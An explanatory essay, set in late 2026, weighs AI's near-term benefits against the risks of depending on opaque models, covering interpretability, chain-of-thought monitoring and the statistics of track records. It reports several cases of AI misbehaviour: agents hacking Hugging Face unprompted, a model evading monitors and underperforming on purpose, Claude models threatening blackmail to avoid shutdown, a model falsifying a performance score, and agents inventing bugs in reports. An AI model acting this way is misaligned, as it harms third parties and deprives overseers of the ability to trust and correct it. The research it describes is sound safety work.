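# Do the near-term benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risk of catastrophe from depending on systems people do not understand?

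## What exactly is being weighed against what?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which normally takes human thought, such as translating a letter or finding a tumour on an X-ray. The best-known systems are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a contract, answer a medical question and write code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. The most capable general-purpose models at any time are called frontier models. In November 2026 they included the recently released Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195*.

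The companies that build these models cannot fully explain how the models produce their outputs. Some people think the benefits justify deploying AI as fast as possible, because every delay harms sick and poor people. Others conclude that relying on systems nobody can fully explain exposes society to failures that nobody could foresee or undo. The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

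### How developers make a model

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a person wrote. If a bank's program charges the wrong interest, a programmer can look for the faulty line. A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units with billions of connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. A unit adds up the numbers that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes a result to the next layer. What the model can do depends on these weights, which nobody writes by hand, so a programmer has no faulty line to look for.

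Training sets the weights. The developer starts with arbitrary values, feeds the network an example and measures how far its output is from the correct one. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict what comes next. An algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. The new weight is w − η × ∂L/∂w, where w is the old weight, L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has learned regularities that no engineer specified. Bengio and colleagues describe an image model in which the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces.

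Developers build an AI system in stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge by training it on material from across the internet, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. Developers may train it further on a narrow collection, such as a large set of radiological images. They may also reward it for answers that human raters prefer, or for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Finally, they add other software around the model, such as filters, a chat window and access to the web. ChatGPT is one such system, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside it.

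A developer can look at every weight of a finished model and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. This is called opacity. Interpretability research aims to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, but has so far made only partial progress.

### Agents, alignment, dependence and catastrophe

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, with little supervision. For example, an agent can book the flights for a holiday, while a chatbot only writes out a plan. Because an agent acts on its own, people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its agents had worked together, without alerting any human, to hack Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software, although nobody had told them to attack it.

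Alignment is the extent to which a system pursues the goals its developers intend. It is separate from capability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled, but they used their skill for something their developers did not want. Not everyone uses the word this way. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that an agent should share the goals of its user, not those of the company that made it. He allows for legal and safety limits, but someone other than the user has to set them, so his view still leaves open whose intentions count.

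People depend on a system when losing it, or discovering it is faulty, would cause serious harm before a substitute could take over. A pupil who writes essays with a chatbot relies on it but does not depend on it in this sense, because she could write the next one herself. A hospital depends on its scan-reading software if it has dismissed its night-shift radiologists. A hidden fault may do more harm than an outage, because errors can pile up for years before anyone notices, and people tend to accept a computer's output without checking it (automation bias). One remedy is to keep people involved so that critical work can continue when an AI system fails. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures work for AI.

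Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential services across a society, or permanent loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster for many firms, but it would count as a catastrophe only if, say, it also shut down hospitals, payments and power across a whole society.

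Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared current models to aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people if they are badly made. He thought later models might be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and so a threat to humanity.

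### The case for rapid deployment

People who want AI in use as quickly as possible rely on four premises.

1. AI brings large gains in health, knowledge and income, and better models will bring larger ones. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Measured outcomes would settle how large the gains are: deaths, recovery times and output per worker where people adopted a tool, against similar places where they did not. Test scores are a poor substitute. In some simulated settings AI systems diagnose more accurately than physicians, yet Bengio and colleagues found them too unreliable for real clinical deployment.

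2. Delay has victims. Some patients will die of diseases for which a cure was a few years away, as Amodei's own father did. How many depends on what holds treatments up, and data on each step from idea to patient would show it. A drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, according to Amodei. If trials are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI capabilities costs patients less than a year of medical progress.

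3. People can correct the harms of AI as they appear, and AI in many hands is the best defence. Zuckerberg argues that one person with superhuman hacking software could break into almost anything, whereas if everyone had it, defenders would harden every system. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, as TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, reported. The relevant evidence is the record of incidents: whether damage grows or shrinks with each generation of models, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg has no answer to a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

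4. If careful developers hold back, less careful ones will take the lead. Zuckerberg thinks that a delay of even a month in American releases could put the country's lead at risk. To test this, one would need to know how far apart the best American and Chinese models are, and whether each government could verify that the other had slowed down.

### The case against it

The opposing case also has four premises.

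1. Nobody can explain or reliably predict what frontier models do. Researchers could refute this by using a model's internal computations to forecast its failures before they happen, or by showing that tests before release match behaviour afterwards. At present the match is poor, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

2. Society is coming to depend on these models faster than it prepares substitutes. Here the evidence is within reach. Organisations can switch an AI system off for a day and see what stops, count the staff who can still do the work by hand, and check how many of their suppliers use the same model.

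3. A failure could be too large to repair. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of AI, told TVW that superintelligent AI would go "catastrophically wrong" if people built it with current methods and current understanding. No experiment can settle this directly, since nobody can observe the event and then try again. Near misses, laboratory studies of misbehaving models and analyses of how a failure would spread can make the premise more or less credible. They cannot do much more than that.

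4. Slower growth of capabilities would buy time that researchers can use. Amodei grants that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous agents. Now, he believes, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 for a framework to slow development, according to Platformer. What would count as evidence is a record of falling failure rates in models of equal capability when their developers take longer over them.

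A person can accept much of both lists, believing that AI saves lives and that nobody can explain how it works. The sharpest disagreement is over whether people can correct failures in time. If they always can, moving quickly carries little risk. But if a single failure could be irreversible, a long record of successful corrections is only weak evidence that continuing is safe.

A hospital can measure the effect of a new tool within a few years, but there may be no clear evidence of the gravest risks until late. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

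### Three comparisons

People who ask whether AI is worth the risk may have any of three comparisons in mind:

- today's AI against no AI;
- faster against slower growth of frontier capabilities;
- building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at some point against never building it.

Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 scans a year and uses an AI tool to flag suspected tumours. In this made-up example, the tool catches 6 tumours per 10,000 scans that the radiologists would have missed, and next year's version would catch 8. Switching the tool off would mean 30 more missed tumours every year. Slowing the frontier by one year would leave the current tool in use and at worst delay the better version, which would mean 10 more missed tumours in that year only. The loss may be smaller still, because the better version might come from training an existing model on more scans, with no advance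 at the frontier. A permanent ban on superintelligence would cause neither of these losses. It would instead forgo the cures and wealth that only a superintelligence could have provided, and we can't estimate how large those are from hospital records.

The risks differ too. An AI that reads scans can miss tumours or break down on a busy night, but it cannot hack another company. The hospital can therefore have excellent reasons to keep its tool, but they have almost no bearing on whether OpenAI should train a more capable agent.

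Several people in the debate answer the questions separately. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block unsafe frontier models, and he also wants quicker approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 call for a pause, wants to keep "controllable AI tools" while governments pause the development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, goes further on superintelligence. He thinks every alternative to letting AI systems take charge is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence in the first place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His comparison applies to the question about superintelligence, not to the scan reader.

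In practice, the three are connected. If the hospital's tool runs on a general-purpose model, the hospital's fees help pay for the next model, and a country with many such hospitals will find it harder to stop the company that maintains their software. Keeping today's tools may therefore make a later halt more difficult, but someone can consistently support both.

Amodei (2026) objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that asking whether the benefits are worth the risks treats AI as a bet with fixed odds, when the odds depend on how developers build it and how societies govern it. This matters most for the choice of pace, since a slower pace is supposed to change the probability of disaster as well as its date.

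### Who stands where in late 2026

- Accelerationists, among them the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the long-time head of the chip maker Nvidia, want AI to advance quickly under light regulation, and Zuckerberg shares their opposition to an industry-wide slowdown.
- Developers who ask for pacing, chiefly Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, want capabilities to grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, though Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".
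- Advocates of a ban include Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants superintelligence outlawed for good, and the computer scientist David Krueger, who in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* demanded an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.
- Sceptics of both the promise and the danger include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and who expect effects on the scale of electricity, good and bad, over decades.

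People called AI sceptics can doubt different things. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics and that their doubts are about the speed of change. The writer Cory Doctorow doubts the technology itself. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes him calling AI "just a word guessing program".

None of these proposals would make a hospital give up a working AI system for reading scans. But Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethicist formerly at Google, and others in her field criticize today's AI, citing biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of them see talk of superintelligence as a distraction from harms that people already suffer.

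## What do the makers of AI systems not understand about them?

AI developers admit that they do not understand their own models. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows in any precise way why it chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", although doctors prescribed many drugs before anyone knew how they worked. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025). He compared them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

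People can fail to understand a model in several ways. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes when they go home. Its makers may be unable to answer any of these questions:

- Why did it produce this output? One summary left out a penicillin allergy. The model may have missed the allergy, or it may have registered it and still left it out.
- What is it able to do? The hospital tested only summaries, but the same model might also be able to find a security flaw in the hospital's network.
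- How will it behave in situations unlike its tests? Next year's notes may describe a new disease, or someone may have altered them to mislead the model.
- What goals, if any, has training given it? It may aim at accurate summaries, or at summaries that doctors approve of. Nobody will notice the difference until a doctor approves a wrong one.

An answer to one question about a model may not help answer another, or even the same question about a different task. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that explaining why a model copies a name in certain prompts does not explain why it writes code or refuses unsafe requests.

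### How researchers look inside a model

Interpretability researchers mostly study why a model produced an output. A model turns the words it receives into the words it produces by computing long lists of numbers, called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single neuron, one of the network's calculating units, usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

The likely reason is that a model has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap (superposition). For example, a model with two neurons could store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, like three arrows on a sheet of paper. The overlap causes few errors as long as the model seldom uses two of the concepts at once. In symbols, an activation h is roughly a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, where each d is the pattern for one concept and each a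 is how strongly that concept is present. At any moment, most of the a's are zero.

Researchers call these patterns features. They train a separate network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find them, and then label each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The team gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The team found out which in three steps.

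1. Find the features. The team built a stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million features, and identified the groups active on this sentence. They included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".
2. Trace how the features influence one another. "Dallas" strengthened "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together strengthened "say Austin". A shortcut operated alongside this route.
3. Change a feature and check the prediction. When the team suppressed "Dallas" in the original model, "Texas" weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", it answered "Sacramento".

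The last step is essential because the researchers had traced the stand-in and could not be sure the original worked the same way. A sensible label proves little by itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that features from untrained models, whose weights are random, get labelling scores similar to those from trained ones. It also cites a study which found that repeating the search on the same model and data produces different features.

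The method can also uncover abilities that nobody knew about. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise rhyming verse, looking for a rhyme only at the end of each line. They found instead that it often had candidate rhymes active before it began the line. But they found such planning in only about half the poems they examined, and they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

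### Reading concepts that a model does not write down

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

The researchers use a tool called the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a slight change to the activation at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, for the current word and later ones. This effect varies with the text, so they average it over 1,000 prompts. For each layer, this gives a grid of numbers, J = average of ∂h_final/∂h, where h is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last one. They multiply a new activation by J, then apply the model's usual method of turning final activations into words. This produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the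 model more likely to write, now or later. The team uses the term "J-space" for combinations of up to about 25 of the patterns behind these words.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

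They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers. The two should have taken effect at the same depth if the "spider" pattern already contained a trace of the answer "8", so the model seems to have used the concept before it had computed the answer.

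But much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns, the model still wrote fluently and could pull facts out of a text, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

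Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space with the lens is enough to catch dangerous plans. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might become automatic and never appear there. The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings.

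Anthropic invited outside experts to assess the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) largely accepted its main findings. One of the experts, Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model, but he also expects many false alarms and does not think it will reliably flag everything important. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique meets that standard.

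### How much can these methods explain?

Nobody knows what share of a frontier model's behaviour researchers can explain. The available percentages measure other things. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations at any layer, but it influences some tasks much more than others. Gurnee and colleagues' 70% success rate applies to short factual questions with a known intermediate step, not to the model's behaviour as a whole.

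Counting concepts gives an even lower figure. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's features.

Researchers get far better results on models built to be easy to interpret, such as the one described in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). For each of 15 prompts, they looked for a small group of neurons that could reproduce the model's behaviour with all the others switched off. They found such a group for 14 prompts, with a score of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and it typically needed only about a dozen neurons. This shows that not every neural network has to be opaque, but it doesn't establish that anyone can build a frontier model this way.

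Since Amodei's essay, the tools have become more practical and take less work to use. In 2025 researchers found circuits, the chains of features behind a behaviour, largely by hand. The Jacobian lens needs only one multiplication per layer once someone has calculated the grid. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced another method, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is accurate. The descriptions can still be false, so auditors have to check them by other means.

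In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nanda's assessment suggests that the field was still well short of that goal in mid-2026. Amodei expected a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and worried that powerful models would arrive sooner.

### Reading the chain of thought

Tracing features through a long piece of reasoning takes a great deal of computing power, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). Developers therefore rely heavily on monitoring the chain of thought instead, which takes less computing power. The chain of thought is the text that a model writes while working through a problem, and a person or another AI model can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to fake a result. OpenAI says this kind of monitoring has helped its researchers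 reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

But a model's chain of thought may leave out what mattered, or give a reason that played no part. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A developer who reads only the chain of thought cannot tell a true account from a plausible one.

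The text may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect from the model's chain of thought than it was with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

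There was reassuring evidence too. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company saw no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests, and it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. These results may well reflect better behaviour, but a fall in flags is harder to interpret when a model reveals less of its reasoning, because some misbehaviour may have gone unseen. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of auditing models beyond their chain of thought.

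A design change could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes a word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard. Several OpenAI researchers knew of the danger, since they had co-signed a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

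### Testing how a model behaves

The other substitute is to give a model many tasks and record what it does, which requires no knowledge of its internal workings. Such testing is good at finding common faults but much weaker at ruling out rare ones.

Suppose a hospital checks 3,000 AI-written summaries and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. But a model that writes a million summaries a day across many hospitals could still make as many as 1,000 serious errors a day. The calculation also assumes that future notes resemble the ones in the test.

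Developers also have difficulty establishing what a model cannot do. If a model finds a security flaw, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they may have phrased the task badly or given it the wrong tools. The model may even have failed on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are similarly hard to rule out because, as Amodei noted, developers can discover them only by trying.

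Tests are also a poor guide if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI measured a rise in it in September 2025. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an article about natural language autoencoders, reports that a Claude model internally recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. This may do little harm in a coding test, where a model has no obvious reason to behave better than usual, but it could make the results of a test of honesty or obedience worthless.

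In a test by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this situation, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with recognising a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour therefore probably depended partly on recognising the test. How much it depended on this is uncertain, because switching off patterns puts a model into a state that does not occur in ordinary use.

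### What goals has training given a model?

A model's goals are the least understood item on the hospital's list. Training rewards a model for its outputs, and different goals can lead to the same outputs. A model that aims at accuracy and one that aims at approval will write identical summaries as long as the doctors who rate them catch every mistake. A model may also have no lasting goals, only many habits that depend on the situation.

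Researchers test whether their tools can detect a goal by deliberately training one into a model. Anthropic's researchers trained a model in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. Its output could look harmless on ordinary coding requests, but the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its response. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a similar exercise, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded even without access to the model's training data.

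These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew there was something to find. A goal that arose by accident might leave fainter traces, and nobody would know which words to look for. Anthropic found one unplanned case while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. This is good evidence that something in the model represented the edit as manipulation, but it doesn't establish whether the model had a lasting tendency to cheat or took one bad shortcut.

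Researchers have also begun to change such tendencies and examine what changes inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 on what it would write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it on 27 cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The model had to write a progress report, which was scored for dishonesty on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. After the training, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns that the training had strengthened for words such as "honest", the score rose again to 0.22. They could therefore explain most of the improvement on this test, but they do not yet know how widely the technique works.

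In 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI outside artificial settings. The break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that agents can act against their developers' wishes and harm a real company, whatever led them to do it.

### What developers do understand

Developers might reply that they know a great deal about the aspects of their models that matter. They designed the training process, they can forecast how models improve as they get larger, and they measure average performance on thousands of tasks. Amodei mentions economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as other things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

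Developers can estimate how well a very expensive language model will predict text before they pay to train it, because the error falls along a fairly smooth curve as they use more computing power. A simple version of the curve is L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the error, C is computing power, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from small, cheap training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power lowers the error by about 11%, and a hundred times as much lowers it by about 21%.

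But L is an average over an enormous amount of text. The same small fall in L could come from slightly better grammar everywhere or from a new ability to write malicious software, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Developers can use such forecasts to predict that the next model will be more capable, but not exactly what it will be able to do.

A model's average performance is most informative about tasks like those it was tested on. A hospital that has carefully checked a large sample of a model's patient summaries can predict roughly how many errors the model will make next month on similar patients. That may be enough to plan staffing. But the hospital still cannot tell why the model left out one patient's allergy, or whether the error rate will stay the same when a new disease arrives. It also cannot infer the model's goals, because models with different goals can have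 the same average error.

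## Does a system have to be understood before people can safely depend on it?

People have long depended on medicines that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades without knowing how it worked, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods, after more than fifty years of use. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both drugs because they helped. By the same reasoning, a hospital choosing an AI tool should find out how often it is right compared with the doctors who would otherwise do the work, which matters much more than how the tool reaches its answers.

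Medicine also has many examples of plausible explanations that were wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate. A hospital that insists on an explanation may therefore choose the less accurate of two tools and miss cancers that the other would have found.

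The philosopher Juan Durán has developed this idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine. They argued that a doctor has good reason to believe an algorithm's output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she cannot see how that process works.

However, a high accuracy score is not enough to make a system safe to depend on. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with roughly 95% accuracy. He argues that its output still gives no reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, not on facial features such as the curve of the mouth. Durán therefore looks for three kinds of evidence: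 the software's technical performance, its fit with established knowledge, and scrutiny by other people, who may try to repeat the results. Even then, a system may be reliable in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, reportedly did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement.

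Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, agreed with some of their arguments but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this gap between belief and action. For example, a doctor may know that a tool is right nine times in ten and still have to decide whether to operate on a patient it could be wrong about.

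*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that generative models will inevitably produce some falsehoods, and that no single faulty part of the computation causes them. On this view, scientists who need rigorous results have to learn what kinds of errors a model makes and where they come from, so they cannot ignore opacity altogether. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) maintains that a doctor needs to know whether a model has grasped how a disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together, or is only repeating medical language. She could check the model's record instead if the disease were common, but for a new disease there is no record, and she has little else to go on.

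### The case for models that people can read

Hospitals and courts may be able to use models that are both accurate and understandable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

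A simple model also leaves less room for human error. If clerks enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, only about 27% of forms (0.99¹³⁰) will have no mistakes. Rudin suspects many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. They would see at once if a model with three rules left it out.

Rudin distrusts after-the-fact explanations of opaque models. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. It may also match the model's outputs while relying on different factors. ProPublica built a simple imitation of COMPAS that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

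A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where fewer of them died. A doctor who used its predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed people. If she had been able to read the model, she might have noticed the problem in time. Defenders of opaque tools reply that the predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that nobody had tested the model for deciding who should receive it. But such a test might have revealed the flaw through patients' deaths, a risk that reading the model would have avoided.

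Rudin had worked on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. But her strongest evidence comes from predictions based on tables of data. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can summarise any patient's notes or repair a program. For such work, the alternative to an opaque model is usually a person, and the main reason to use the model is its track record.

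### What can a record of success prove?

The hospital that found no serious errors in 3,000 summaries could be fairly confident that the error rate was no higher than 1 in 1,000. This is an example of a general rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

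(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the actual rate may be far lower.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this, and any death would increase the miles needed. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

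The task is easier for less serious harm. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. A larger fleet also helps, since 2,000 cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But the cars would be on public roads throughout, so many people would be exposed to the risk before some of the evidence about deaths arrived.

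Suppose a society will accept an AI system only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000 a year. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this limit would take 3 ÷ 0.0001, or 30,000, system-years without a catastrophe. Twenty developers, each running one fully independent system, would need 1,500 years. If the world's AI systems are so closely connected that they count as one, ten years without a catastrophe would still be compatible with an annual risk of about 26%. A few years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence that the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000.

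### Why copies of a model are not separate trials

Copies of a model have the same weights, so if a particular phrase or a new kind of request makes one of them misbehave, it will probably do the same to the others. A developer could therefore run 30,000 copies for a year, collect 30,000 system-years without a failure, and still miss a flaw because the phrase or request that triggers it never came up that year.

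Statisticians treat n trials that tend to fail together as equivalent to roughly n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between failures, from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for copies that always fail together. If ρ is only 0.01, a million copies are equivalent to about 100 independent trials, and further copies add almost nothing. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, rather than the 3 in a million that a million independent trials would give.

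Copies still provide useful evidence about some errors. If a model occasionally misreads unclear handwriting, a million notes from different doctors will give a good estimate of how often it does so. They provide much less evidence about a flaw that needs a rare trigger and affects every copy at once.

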